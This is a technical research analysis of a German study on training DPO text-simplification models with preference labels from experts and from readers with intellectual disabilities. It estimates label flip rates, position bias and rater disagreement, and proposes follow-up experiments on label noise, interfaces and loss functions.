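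### Better labels or a better method

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* compares the two remedies. Better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%, considerably more than switching from DPO to PPO improved any category. The comparison is rough because these percentages come from different tests, but the study ranked data quality first among the factors it examined. Gao and colleagues cite the same finding.

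*What Matters in Data for DPO?* adds that the quality of the chosen texts matters most, while that of the rejected texts often has a limited effect. This may help explain the teaching assistants' success, since their own writing became part of the chosen set. In the German study, a fine-tuned model wrote both texts in every pair. If the target readers' flip rate was 0.37, they preferred the text labelled "chosen" in less than two thirds of pairs. By their standards, the chosen texts would then have been only slightly better than the rejected ones.

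Gao and colleagues mostly obtained higher win rates with the most self-consistent target readers, which fits this explanation, although the test labels had also changed. Another learning method may improve the experts' models considerably, because these models correctly predicted far fewer choices than the experts' agreement would allow. For the target readers, the most realistic benefit of a more cautious method is a model that stays closer to its reference when the labels are not very informative.

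## Whether the labels show disagreement or inconsistency

Readers with firm but conflicting tastes would have repeated their earlier choices, so low self-agreement is evidence that the target readers didn't have such tastes. It can't distinguish readers who lacked preferences from readers who found the task confusing, but repeated pairs can show how much of the German result could come from diverse preferences.

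### Two groups that look the same to DPO

The proof by Chidambaram and colleagues implies that two groups of equal size with firm, opposite preferences produce the same pooled choices as a single group in which everyone guesses. In both cases, the pooled DPO loss is smallest when the two texts have equal implicit rewards.

Researchers can distinguish a group split evenly into two camps from a group of people who guess by asking each person the same question again. Members of the two camps repeat their choice every time, while guessers repeat theirs half the time. Asking more people once each does not separate the groups, because two people drawn at random from either one agree half the time.

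Let $q$ be the probability that a particular person chooses text A. If the average of $q$ across the group is one half, the share of repeated pairs on which people give the same answer twice is

$$\text{share of matching repeats} = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\,\text{Var}(q)$$

Pooling everyone's choices gives only the average of $q$, the probability that a person picks a given response from a pair. If each person judges the same pair several times, we can also estimate how much $q$ varies between people. This variance is 0.25 when people split into two equal camps, with $q$ always 0 or 1, and zero when everyone guesses, with $q$ always 0.5.

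Kraus and Kroll instead propose interpreting disagreement according to the kind of task. When people count the words in a document, there is one right answer, so disagreement is noise. When a judgement depends on people's experiences and beliefs, disagreement is a signal that developers should keep, although Kraus and Kroll warn that some of it will still be noise. Which of two texts a reader understands better is subjective, so this rule would support keeping disagreement among the target readers. Researchers can use repeated pairs to check whether that disagreement reflects stable differences.

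Most datasets don't allow this check. Ghafouri and colleagues chose their two datasets partly because, in the more widely used ones, the same person rarely judges an output twice. The German study included repeated judgements by design, which makes it unusually informative despite its small size.

### From repeated answers to a flip rate

Vision researchers call this kind of repetition a double pass. *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning* explains that if somebody responds differently to two identical stimuli, the difference must come from the person.

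A simple model turns self-agreement into $\varepsilon$, the flip rate in conservative and robust DPO. Like those losses, it assumes that the person has a stable preference on every pair and that flips are independent and equally likely on all pairs. Two answers then match if both are right, with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2$, or if both are wrong, with probability $\varepsilon^2$. If people choose each of the two texts about equally often overall, chance agreement is one half, and kappa is

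$$\kappa = 2\big[(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2\big] - 1 = (1-2\varepsilon)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1-\sqrt{\kappa}}{2}$$

Mean self-agreement of 0.57 for the experts and 0.07 for the target readers therefore corresponds to flip rates of about 0.12 and 0.37. At the target readers' flip rate, 63% of labels still match the reader's preference, even though repeated answers match each other only 53% of the time.

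### How well a model could predict such answers

Agreement between people limits what a pooled model can predict. Self-agreement limits even a model that knows each person's stable preferences, because it would fail to predict the flipped answers. If every pair has the same flip rate $\varepsilon$, that model's win rate could not exceed $1-\varepsilon$, which is 0.88 for the experts and 0.63 for the target readers.

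The limit is lower if the flips are concentrated on near-ties. In an extreme case, people have a firm preference on some pairs and guess on the rest. Kappa is then the share of pairs on which they have a preference. The experts would have preferences on 57% of pairs and the target readers on 7%, so the best possible win rates would be 0.79 and 0.53.

*The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching* uses these two cases as bounds. In its experiments, the second half of each 100-trial block repeated the first half in a different order. If an observer gives the same answer on a share $x$ of repeated trials, the best possible model matches that observer's answers on a share of trials between $x$ and $(1+\sqrt{2x-1})/2$.

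The three expert-trained models had a mean win rate of 0.61, well below the experts' range of 0.79 to 0.88. Models can come much closer to such limits. In *Modeling second-order boundary perception*, researchers trained models on 3,000 of an observer's responses to visual patterns and tested them on another 1,000 patterns that the observer saw twice. Two of the models matched the observers' answers almost as often as the observers gave the same answer both times, although only five observers took part. These patterns are much simpler than sentences, but the comparison is further evidence that DPO fell short on the experts' labels.

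The models trained on the target readers' labels had a mean win rate of 0.49, compared with a range of 0.53 to 0.63. The experts' models covered 30% to 40% of the distance from chance to the limit. If the target readers' models had covered the same share of their shorter distance, their win rates would have been only 0.51 to 0.54.

This estimate does not assume any disagreement between the target readers. Even if all twelve had wanted the same thing, and DPO had worked as well for them as it did for the experts, Gao and colleagues would probably have found win rates close to one half. They had about 301 test labels, but would have needed about 1,000 to reliably distinguish 0.54 from guessing. The estimate may even be too high, because inconsistent labels also make training harder.

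### Separating disagreement from unreliable answers

Two people who want exactly the same thing will often give different answers if both answer inconsistently. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman devised a correction for this problem. Suppose that two people's stable preferences have a correlation of $c$, which is 1 if they always prefer the same text, 0 if their preferences are unrelated, and −1 if they always prefer opposite texts. Each person's flips weaken the relationship between their answers, by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon_1$ for one and $1-2\varepsilon_2$ for the other. These factors are the square roots of the two people's self-agreement, so

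$$\kappa_{12} = c\,\sqrt{\kappa_1}\sqrt{\kappa_2}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad c = \frac{\kappa_{12}}{\sqrt{\kappa_1\kappa_2}}$$

Here $\kappa_{12}$ is the agreement between the two people, and $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are their self-agreement scores. The correction divides $\kappa_{12}$ by the geometric mean of $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$.

*Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) compares groups of annotators by applying Spearman's correction to kappa. It uses four million judgements of facial expressions, made in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. The paper divides the agreement between two groups by the geometric mean of the agreement within each group. Agreement within a group falls when its members are inconsistent, but also when they want different things. Dividing by annotators' agreement with themselves instead can separate these two causes.

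The experts' agreement with each other averaged 0.37 across the three models. Dividing this by their mean self-agreement of 0.57 gives a correlation of about 0.64 between their stable preferences, or 0.66 using the geometric mean for each pair of experts. A correlation of 0.64 means that two experts prefer the same text in about 82% of text pairs. The margin of error is roughly 0.3 either way, so the true correlation could be close to 1, but the best estimate is that the experts' tastes really differed.

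The experts' raw agreement was also fairly normal for this kind of task. Wong and colleagues say that agreement in studies of user satisfaction or preference is typically between 0.3 and 0.5, and they argue against requiring a fixed minimum such as 0.6.

For the target readers, the same calculation divides an average agreement of 0.002 by a self-agreement of 0.07, which gives 0.03. This is almost meaningless as evidence that their preferences had nothing in common, because small errors in either figure would change the result greatly. If their between-person agreement were really 0.05, the correlation would be 0.7. If their self-agreement were really zero, they would have no stable preferences to compare. Three readers also had slightly negative self-agreement scores, so the geometric mean for a pair is undefined if it includes one of them and misleading if it includes two.

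The correction also shows that testing expert-trained models on the labels of the four most self-consistent target readers could reveal little. Even if those readers had wanted exactly what the experts wanted, the models' errors and the readers' inconsistency would have limited the expected win rate to about 0.54 to 0.56. A test set of roughly 128 pairs is too small to distinguish that from one half.

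It would be better to compare the labels directly, since both groups labelled the same 3,009 pairs. The two groups' labels would match on about 60% of pairs if all the target readers and experts had the same preferences, and on about 50% if the groups' preferences were unrelated. With this many pairs, the margin of error would be less than two percentage points. Gao and colleagues do not report the match rate, but it should be possible to calculate it from their published dataset.

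### What the preference for the right-hand side explains

The target readers chose the left-hand text only 36.65% of the time. To see how much inconsistency this could cause, suppose that a share $b$ of all answers went to the right-hand text whatever it said, and that all other answers accurately recorded stable preferences. Since the sides were random, half of these accurate answers would go to the left:

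$$\frac{1-b}{2} = 0.3665, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b \approx 0.27$$

Both answers to a repeated pair would reflect the reader's preference, and therefore match, with probability $(1-b)^2$, or 0.54. Otherwise, at least one answer would depend on the side, and the two would match half the time because the sides were shuffled again. Self-agreement would therefore be 0.54, similar to the experts' and far above the observed 0.07.

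This is also the lowest value that such a habit could produce. The average self-agreement would be higher if some readers had a strong habit and others had none, and higher still, at 0.73, if readers used the right-hand button only for the 27% of pairs on which they had no preference.

Habits in both directions could lower self-agreement further, because the 36.65% figure reflects only the difference between right-hand and left-hand habits. To bring self-agreement down to 0.07, about half of all answers would have to go to the right out of habit, and nearly another quarter to the left. Readers who answered like this would be ignoring the texts three quarters of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. Each reader's share of left-hand choices would show whether some favoured the left, but the study reports only the group's share.

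*Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker are associated* estimates both position bias and other noise in listeners' choices between two sounds, using how often they repeat an answer and how often they choose the first sound. In a similar calculation for the target readers, 27% of answers are attributed to a habit of choosing the right-hand option. Removing this position bias would lower the flip rate only from 0.37 to about 0.32, the rate in the remaining answers.

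### How precise the repeats are

The margin of error of about 0.3 on one reader's self-agreement corresponds to a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 0.15.

The self-agreement scores of the ten target readers with usable repeats have a standard deviation of 0.11. If all ten had the same true self-agreement of 0.07, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.15. The expected highest score would be about 0.31, and the expected average of the top four would be about 0.21. The actual figures were 0.30 and 0.17. The repeats therefore provide no evidence that any target reader was more consistent than the others.

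The four "most consistent" readers were therefore selected at least partly through luck, and would probably score closer to 0.07 if they repeated the test.

The win rates of models trained and tested on these readers' labels make it less likely that the selection was only luck. If the readers' true self-agreement was 0.07, two of the three win rates (0.61 and 0.58) are close to the maximum of 0.63, whereas the experts' models remained far below their maximum. Some of the four readers may really have been more consistent than the rest, or the small test set may have happened to favour the models.

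Measuring one reader's consistency precisely would take an impractical amount of work. Distinguishing a self-agreement of 0.07 from zero requires about 800 repeats, more than three times as many labels as the average target reader gave. At 60 pairs an hour, the repeats alone would take over 13 hours.

Group averages are more precise. The target readers' mean self-agreement has a margin of error of about 0.10, so their flip rate could be between 0.30 and 0.50, where 0.50 means guessing. The experts' mean has a margin of about 0.12, so their flip rate could be between 0.08 and 0.16.

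### Memory, near-ties and other complications

People who remember their first answer may repeat it without judging the texts again, which would make self-agreement too high and the flip rate too low. Memory could have raised the experts' scores somewhat, although each expert labelled hundreds of similar news sentences. It can't explain the target readers' low scores, since it would have raised those too.

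A long gap between the two judgements reduces the influence of memory. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were, then rated some of the same pairs again after a substantial delay and in the opposite order. Their ratings were still very stable. To check that people were following the task, the study also included pairs of identical responses, which received the highest possible similarity in 46 of 48 ratings. Judging similarity differs from stating a preference, but the same design could guard against memory, position bias and misunderstanding in preference studies.

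In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same chatbot responses twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. By the formula above, the German experts matched their own answers about 79% of the time and the target readers about 53%. The comparison is rough because the chatbot study also let people say that two responses were about the same, which gave them another way to change their answer. Still, the result suggests that users can be quite inconsistent even when they have no intellectual disability and the task is not unusually difficult.

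That study also found that people were inconsistent when they had originally called a response only "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on pairs in which one response was "much better". The inconsistency supports the idea that flips are concentrated on near-ties, and casts doubt on the assumption of a single flip rate. For the target readers, who had trouble with similar texts, the highest possible win rate may well be nearer to 0.53 than to 0.63.

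Preferences can also change during the work. A reader might begin by choosing short texts and later decide that explanations are more helpful, in which case the low self-agreement would reflect a real change of taste. If so, repeated choices should match more often within a session than across sessions, but Gao and colleagues report only one score per person.

Split-half reliability can make labels look far more stable than the people who gave them. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its human judgements into random halves and estimated preferences from each half. The two sets of estimates nearly matched, with reliabilities of 0.975 and 0.966 under its two conditions. The paper cautions that these figures do not set a ceiling on human performance. They describe averages over many judgements, in which individual inconsistencies cancel out.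 If a group of people shared the same preferences but had a self-agreement of only 0.07, the average of about 430 answers to each question would have a reliability of 0.97. The German training data, by contrast, mostly had one answer per pair from each group.

### Diversity beneath the inconsistency

The next table compares the target readers' actual results with those that five possible groups would produce. "Opposed camps" are two equally large sets of people who prefer opposite texts in every pair.

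| Group | Between-person agreement | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Shared preferences, no flips | 1 | 1 |
| Opposed camps, no flips | 0 | 1 |
| Shared preferences, flip rate 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Opposed camps, flip rate 0.37 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Everybody guesses | 0 | 0 |
| Target readers in the German study | 0.002 | 0.07 |

Differences in taste between the target readers cannot alone explain the German data. Readers with firm tastes would have had a self-agreement close to 1, or about 0.54 after allowing for the right-hand bias, even if they disagreed with each other, but no target reader scored above 0.30.

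It is much harder to tell whether the readers also had different preferences, besides being inconsistent. The two groups with a flip rate of 0.37 differ by only 0.07 in between-person agreement. The observed average of 0.002 looks more like opposed camps than shared preferences, but its precision depends on how many readers labelled each shared pair, and the study reports only that at least four did. If all twelve labelled about 42 shared pairs, the margin of error would be about 0.04, which would count against fully shared preferences. If only four did, it would be about 0.12, and the result would fit either possibility. Guessing is also hard to rule out from these figures, because the margin of error for self-agreement includes zero.

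The final evaluation could give a more precise estimate of agreement between readers, to within about 0.07, because all four invited readers judged the same 150 pairs. But Gao and colleagues report only how often each reader chose the DPO models, not how often the readers agreed with one another.

Differences in taste might also appear in each reader's choices across different pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues call this cross-item consistency, meaning whether somebody takes a similar position on different items that raise the same issue. For example, a reader who always prefers the shorter text but has a flip rate of 0.37 would choose the shorter text 63% of the time. With about 250 labels, the margin of error is six percentage points, so this preference would be easy to detect. Weaker preferences, or those that depend on several features at once, would be harder to detect. If some readers clearly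 favoured shorter texts and others longer ones, the group would have real preference diversity despite its low self-agreement. If they all leaned the same way, pooling their labels would be right, and developers would mainly need more labels.

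## Experiments that vary the people, the task and the learning method

The two groups in the German study differed in disability, training and working conditions, so separating these explanations requires experiments that change one at a time. Some of these experiments need only a computer, because Gao and colleagues published their labels. The release contains more labels than they used for training, including some they collected later, and a field marks the ones they trained on.

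The original win rates have a margin of error of nearly six percentage points. Researchers could reduce this margin in every reanalysis by dividing the 3,009 pairs into ten parts and training ten times, leaving out a different part for testing each time. Every label would then be used for testing once, and the margin would shrink to about two points (slightly more in practice, because the ten models share most of their training data).

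### Making the experts' labels as unreliable as the target readers'

Researchers can reverse some of the experts' labels at random and retrain the models. This makes the labels as unreliable as the target readers' but keeps the experts' underlying tastes. If the win rate falls to the target readers' level, unreliable labels are enough to explain the gap between the groups.

The right share of labels to reverse, $\delta$, follows from the link between self-agreement and flip rates:

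$$1-2\delta = \sqrt{0.07/0.57}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \approx 0.32$$

That is around 780 of the 2,407 labels in the experts' training set.

The retrained models need two scores. Testing them on the experts' original labels measures how much the reversals damaged training. Testing them on labels with the same share of reversals allows a fair comparison with the target readers, whose test labels were also unreliable. The two scores would differ substantially even if training suffered no damage, because reversing 32% of the test labels would by itself lower the experts' win rate from 0.61 to 0.54.

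The calculation assumes that target readers make mistakes equally often on every pair. If they instead have firm preferences on a few pairs and guess on the rest, researchers should keep the experts' labels on about 12% of pairs and replace the other labels with coin flips. This also brings self-agreement down to 0.07, but it reverses about 44% of the labels. Running both versions would give a range of results.

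Several studies have run similar experiments on larger datasets. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reversed labels in Anthropic HH, a collection of chatbot comparisons, and trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The table gives the share of test pairs on which the trained model ranked the two answers correctly.

| Labels reversed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
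| Depending on the answers' length | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |

The model began at 63.3%, close to the 0.61 of the German experts' models, and randomly reversing labels reduced its accuracy only modestly. These scores almost certainly come from unreversed test labels, since even a model that had lost no accuracy would score only about 53% if 40% of the test labels were wrong. If the German models lost accuracy in the same proportion, they would score about 0.57 on the experts' original labels and 0.52 on the reversed ones. The target readers' models averaged 0.49, so unreliable labels could plausibly explain most of the gap. However, the German training set is much smaller than Anthropic HH, so unreliable labels might reduce accuracy more.

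Mistakes that depended on length were far more harmful than random ones. Reversing only 10% of the labels this way cut accuracy almost to chance. The scores don't fall steadily as the share of reversed labels rises, so the exact values are probably noisy, but the contrast is clear. A second version of the German test should therefore reverse labels according to features of the texts. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) shows how to do this. A small statistical model calculates a reversal probability from features of each pair, the researchers reverse the labels with high probabilities, and they test the trained model on clean labels.

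Random mistakes explain the final human evaluation less well. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), DPO models beat the supervised fine-tuned model in 72% to 85% of comparisons across four settings, and still won 55% to 70% with 40% of the training labels reversed. The German target readers chose the DPO output only 44% of the time.

Training models on labels chosen by coin flip could help to explain why BERTScores fell by about 0.12 for two of the target readers' models. These new models would have no preferences to learn, so if their scores still fell by about that much, the training procedure would be causing the drop, whatever the readers had answered. Researchers could test the models on the same 800 news sentences, without asking anyone to read anything.

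### Checking whether the analysis could find opposed camps

Reversed labels can come from people who make mistakes or from people who want the opposite. Researchers can simulate both cases by dividing the experts' labels among twelve imaginary readers, with 250 each. In one simulation, every reader reverses a random third of their labels. In the other, eight readers keep all their labels and four reverse all of theirs.

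Pooled DPO should perform about equally badly on both datasets, since a third of the labels are reversed in each. Training that uses the readers' identities should do better only when there are two camps. The simulated camps should be easy to find because the dissenters want the exact opposite on every pair. If this training can't find them, its failure to find camps among the real target readers would be very weak evidence that there are none.

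Once the method has passed this check, researchers can train models for individual readers or for clusters of readers. For a fair comparison, they can train each reader's model on about 200 of that reader's labels, and a pooled model on the same number drawn from all readers. Both models then predict that reader's remaining labels. If readers have different tastes, the personal model should do better.

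Two hundred labels are few for a language model with billions of parameters, so a simpler model that predicts choices from a few features, such as sentence length and word frequency, may be a better first attempt. The experts' agreement with one another is another check, because it suggests that their tastes really differed from other readers'. Clustering should also be repeated with the labels randomly reassigned among readers. Real clusters should predict new answers better than those found in the shuffled data.

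A further reanalysis would use the same number of annotators for each model. Researchers could draw four target readers at random and take 250 labels from each of them and from each of the four experts. Both training sets would then have 1,000 labels from four people. Researchers should repeat this with many different groups of four readers, because any one group might be unusually consistent. If the gap narrows, mixing the tastes of twelve people was part of the problem. If it stays the same, the number of annotators probably mattered little.

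### Keeping the labels and changing the loss

To test the learning method, researchers should change only the loss and keep the labels, starting models and test pairs the same. Conservative DPO, KTO and an explicit reward model are the obvious candidates. Researchers should also rerun ordinary DPO with a lower learning rate and several values of $\beta$. Otherwise, a new method might perform better only because it was tuned more carefully.

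Experiments with artificially reversed preference labels suggest that the choice of loss function can matter a lot. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* also tested Dr. DPO, a variant designed to tolerate unreliable pairs. With 40% of labels reversed, Dr. DPO won 68% to 83% of comparisons with the fine-tuned model, and its win rate was well above ordinary DPO's in all four settings.

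But a loss that is robust to random mistakes may not be robust to systematic ones. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Dr. DPO did better than DPO at every rate of random label reversal. When the researchers instead reversed 40% of the labels according to the answers' length, Dr. DPO's accuracy fell to 44.9%, below both chance and DPO's 52.0%. Which loss suits the target readers therefore depends partly on why their judgements are inconsistent.

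In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), robust variants of DPO tended to do slightly worse than ordinary methods when few labels were wrong, and better when many were. This suggests that a cautious loss would help the target readers' models more than the experts'.

Held-out labels aren't enough to test this, so readers should also judge the new models' outputs. Even then, a cautious loss could raise the head-to-head share from 0.44 to 0.50 just by leaving the model almost unchanged. That would make the service safer, but the model would have learned nothing about what readers want. A new loss should count as a success only if readers prefer the resulting model's outputs to the reference model's.

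### The same readers under two interfaces

To learn how the target readers would have answered on a different screen, researchers must have the same people use two interfaces, because reanalysing existing answers cannot show this. One interface would be the original. The other might place the texts one above the other and add buttons for "both the same" and "I understand neither".

Half the readers would start with the original interface and half with the new one, so that practice and fatigue affect both interfaces equally. Researchers would also make two sets of text pairs of similar difficulty, and show each set on the original interface to half the readers and on the new one to the rest. Both interfaces should show texts that are equally similar to each other. If the new interface also came with more distinct texts, researchers couldn't tell which change had helped.

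Säuberli and colleagues have shown that a balanced design of this kind is practical when the participants are adults with intellectual disabilities. Equal numbers of participants in their study read each version of each text. They varied the texts rather than the interface, but the scheduling problem is the same.

The main outcome would be self-agreement, measured by showing each reader some pairs twice on the same screen. A tie button complicates the comparison between screens because a third option changes how often answers match by chance. Researchers could ask readers who declare a tie to pick a side anyway, then calculate self-agreement on both screens from whichever side readers pick.

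The new screen might raise self-agreement merely by encouraging readers to follow a simple rule, such as choosing the shorter text. To check for this, each reader should see some pairs once on each screen. Suppose the kappa for self-agreement is 0.07 on the original screen and 0.27 on the new one. If both screens record the same preferences, a reader's answers on the two should agree with a kappa of about $\sqrt{0.07 \times 0.27}$, or 0.14. Agreement near zero would suggest that the new screen measures something else.

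Experts should use both interfaces too. If the new interface makes target readers much more consistent and experts only slightly more so, the original interface probably hindered target readers in particular. However, experts could also gain less because they start closer to the maximum and have less room to improve.

### Separating disability, training and working conditions

The German study included no adults who had neither an intellectual disability nor training in simplification. Adding such a group would help separate the effects of disability and training. If these adults are about as consistent as the experts, lack of training can't explain much of the gap. If their consistency is closer to that of the target readers, lack of training becomes a plausible explanation. They are easy to recruit, and ten of them might judge enough repeated pairs in an afternoon.

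Experts should also work under the target readers' conditions. Gao's team partly did this by hiding the original sentences from two of the four experts. A fuller version would also replace the experts' instruction sheet and tutorial video with the short spoken introduction that target readers heard, and would match the length of the sessions. Experts may still be consistent under these conditions, because they read easily. Researchers could imitate the difficulty of reading by asking people to compare texts in a foreign language they read poorly, although language learners' difficulties differ from those of people with intellectual disabilities.

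Half of the target readers and half of the untrained adults, chosen at random, could then practise with feedback. The others would use the tablet for the same amount of time without feedback, so that the effect of familiarity with the tablet isn't mistaken for the effect of training. Practice should teach participants how to use the buttons, not what makes a good simplification. Everyone would judge repeated pairs before and after these sessions.

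All participants need repeated pairs in every session. In the German study, ta13 and ta15 missed the sessions with repeats, so their consistency is unknown. Spreading out the repeats also lets researchers compare answers from the same day with answers from different days. Some repeats could change the button's wording. In a small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, about 13% of participants gave inconsistent scores to prompts that differed only slightly in wording.

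### Pairs with a known easier text

Pairs in which one text is plainly easier to read rule out the possibility that a reader has no preference. For example, an experiment could pair a dense sentence from a legal notice with a short version in everyday words. A reader who cannot choose reliably between them has probably misunderstood the task, stopped reading or pressed the wrong button.

These pairs also solve a problem in Cai and Li's model, in which a careless person with a strong preference looks the same as an attentive person with a weak one. If every attentive reader would choose the easier text, a reader with attentiveness $\eta$ chooses it with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\eta$. A reader who chooses the easier text in 80% of the pairs therefore has an attentiveness of 0.6.

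Twenty pairs are enough for a useful check on one person. Somebody who guesses will get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, while somebody who is right on 90% of pairs will reach that score about 99% of the time. Measuring one reader's self-agreement, by contrast, takes hundreds of repeats.

The weak point is deciding which text is easier. Linguists may misjudge what target readers find difficult, so a separate group of target readers should first answer comprehension questions about the texts. The pairs should also vary in length and layout, so that readers can't pass by always choosing the shorter text.

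### Showing target readers the expert-trained models

Nobody has asked the German target readers whether they like the expert-trained models. These readers could start by judging the same 150 pairs of outputs that the experts judged in the final evaluation.

Target readers should also compare the expert-trained models with the models trained on their own group's labels. If they prefer the expert-trained models, a service can use experts' labels while researchers look for better ways to ask readers what they prefer, whatever caused the original failure. The comparison should include comprehension questions or a separate check by people who see the original sentences, in case the expert-trained models' text is easier to read partly because it leaves things out.

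### What each explanation predicts

Each column assumes that one explanation is the whole story. "Consistent" refers to people's agreement with their own earlier answers.

| Experiment | Readers disagree with one another | Answers are unstable | The task distorts answers | DPO is unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse experts' labels at random | Win rate stays above the target readers' | Falls to the target readers' level | Falls to that level if readers' mistakes are random | Falls with DPO, but less with another method |
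| Equal numbers of annotators and labels | Gap between the groups narrows | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| One model per reader or cluster | Win rates rise | Stay near one half | Stay near one half | Change little |
| New loss, same labels | No single model pleases most readers | Less damage, but no improvement on the reference model | Less damage, but no improvement on the reference model | Readers prefer the new model to the reference model |
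| Same readers, two interfaces | Consistent on both | Inconsistent on both | More consistent on the better one | Consistent on both |
| Experts under target readers' conditions | Remain consistent | Remain consistent | Become less consistent | Remain consistent |
| Practice for a random half of lay users | No change | Little change, unless practice helps people form preferences | More consistent | No change |
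| Pairs with a known easier text | Nearly always right | Nearly always right | Many mistakes | Nearly always right |
| Target readers judge expert-trained models | Readers split, each answering consistently | Share near one half | Share near one half, further from it on a better screen | No clear prediction |

The target readers' low self-agreement rules out two of the columns as complete explanations, because firm tastes and sound labels would each have made these readers consistent. Either column could still be part of the explanation.

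### How many answers the experiments need

Suppose readers truly prefer a new model's output on 60% of pairs. If they never made mistakes, about 150 comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting this with a one-sided test at the 5% level. With mistakes, the recorded share moves closer to one half, and the number of comparisons grows:

$$n \approx \frac{150}{\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is self-agreement. The experts would need about 270 comparisons. At the target readers' flip rate of 0.37, the recorded share is only about 52.6%, and the test needs about 2,200 comparisons.

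The next table converts such numbers into time, at the 60 pairs an hour that target readers managed.

| Purpose | Judgements | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a true 60% preference, no mistakes | 150 | 2.5 hours |
| Detect a true 60% preference, flip rate 0.37 | 2,200 | 37 hours |
| Measure a group's self-agreement to within a standard error of 0.05 | 400 repeats | 7 hours |
| Detect a rise of 0.2 in self-agreement between two interfaces | 1,600 | 27 hours |
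| Check one reader with clear-cut pairs | 20 | 20 minutes |

The 400 repeats are enough only if the readers have already judged the pairs once for another purpose. The interface experiment needs 400 pairs per screen, each shown twice. Comparing a practised half of the readers with an unpractised half takes about the same number.

Some effects may be larger than a 60% preference. The four readers in the final evaluation chose the DPO output 44% of the time. Correcting for their self-agreement of 0.17 suggests that they truly preferred it on only about 35% of pairs. If target readers liked the expert-trained models as much as these four disliked their own, the recorded share would be about 56%, and about 380 comparisons would be enough.

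Readers may differ in how much they like a model, so new studies should recruit more people and ask less of each, rather than collect thousands of answers from a handful. If readers' recorded preference shares varied with a standard deviation of five percentage points, twelve readers making 2,200 comparisons between them would have about a 43% chance of detecting a 60% preference in the wider population. Sixty readers making the same total would have a 68% chance. For the same reason, new studies should use many different source sentences, rather than the 50 in the German evaluation.

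### What the work would ask of participants

An evaluation with 20 readers would take about 70 hours in total, or three and a half hours each, if it included 2,200 comparisons, the interface experiment and 20 clear-cut pairs per reader. At the German study's rate of 10 euros an hour, paying the readers would cost about 700 euros. Supervision would cost extra, but money for participants is not the main obstacle. Three and a half hours of comparing similar sentences is a lot to ask, and tired readers would give worse answers.

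Säuberli and colleagues ran their experiment in three sessions on separate days, with four texts in each, and invited participants to take a break after every text. They tested at most five people with intellectual disabilities at a time, compared with up to twelve in the other group, so that they could help quickly and keep waiting times short. Before the main study, they tried out the app with three people and the whole procedure with another three. Half-hour sessions of about 30 pairs would be a reasonable starting point for the new experiments, but researchers should use a pilot to set the length.

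Consent forms should be easy to understand and should ask separately about publishing anonymised data. Both German-language studies used forms in simplified language, and in Gao's a coordinator read the form aloud. In the study by Säuberli and colleagues, five of the 36 participants agreed to take part but not to the publication of their anonymised data. The separate question is needed because several of the reanalyses require data showing which labels came from the same person. People who refuse publication should still be able to participate.

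Training a model for each reader also raises ethical and legal problems. Gao and colleagues argue that building user profiles of people with intellectual disabilities is unethical, and say that many jurisdictions prohibit it. A model that predicts one reader's choices is close to such a profile. For a diagnostic experiment, researchers could identify readers by code and delete the personal models afterwards, but an ethics committee would have to decide whether that is enough.

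New studies should also be careful about which participants they exclude. According to Gao's team, a participant who admitted to having difficulty with the task might not have been invited back. This is considerate and probably improves the labels, but it removes the people who could best reveal what is wrong with the task. Researchers could offer them a short interview instead of more pairs to label.

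### Results that would remain ambiguous

If randomly reversing some of the experts' labels lowers their win rate to the target readers' level, unreliable labels may be enough to explain the gap between the groups. But the result wouldn't show why the target readers' labels were unreliable, or rule out a minority with opposite tastes.

A win rate that stays higher after the reversals would also be hard to interpret, because the target readers might disagree with one another or their mistakes might depend on features of the texts. The difference would probably also be small. If the experts' models fell to 0.52, even a target group with no shared preferences would be only two points lower, and cross-validation could barely detect that.

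Interacting causes are a bigger problem. Suppose the target readers form two equal groups with opposite tastes and also struggle with the task. Suppose too that a better interface lowers their flip rate from 0.37 to 0.12, the experts' rate. The table shows the highest win rate any model could reach.

| | One pooled model | One model per camp |
|---|---|---|
| Original interface | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Better interface | 0.50 | 0.88 |

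Testing the new interface with pooled training would show no improvement in the win rate, and the team might conclude that the task was fine. Training separate models without changing the interface would bring a modest improvement at best, because the labels would still be unreliable. The full benefit appears when both change, so the interface experiment should record who gave each label and measure self-agreement as well as the win rate.

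A new loss might also fail on the existing labels but succeed on better ones, so a failed reanalysis would not rule out DPO as a cause. Practice can make the explanations harder to tell apart if it moves the readers' choices towards the experts'.

### Which experiment to run first

The label-reversal test should come first, together with the coin-flip run and the simulated camps. It takes no participant's time and addresses the largest open question about the published result, which is whether unreliable labels alone could have produced such low win rates. The coin-flip run would show whether DPO, as the team set it up, damages a model even when there is nothing to learn.

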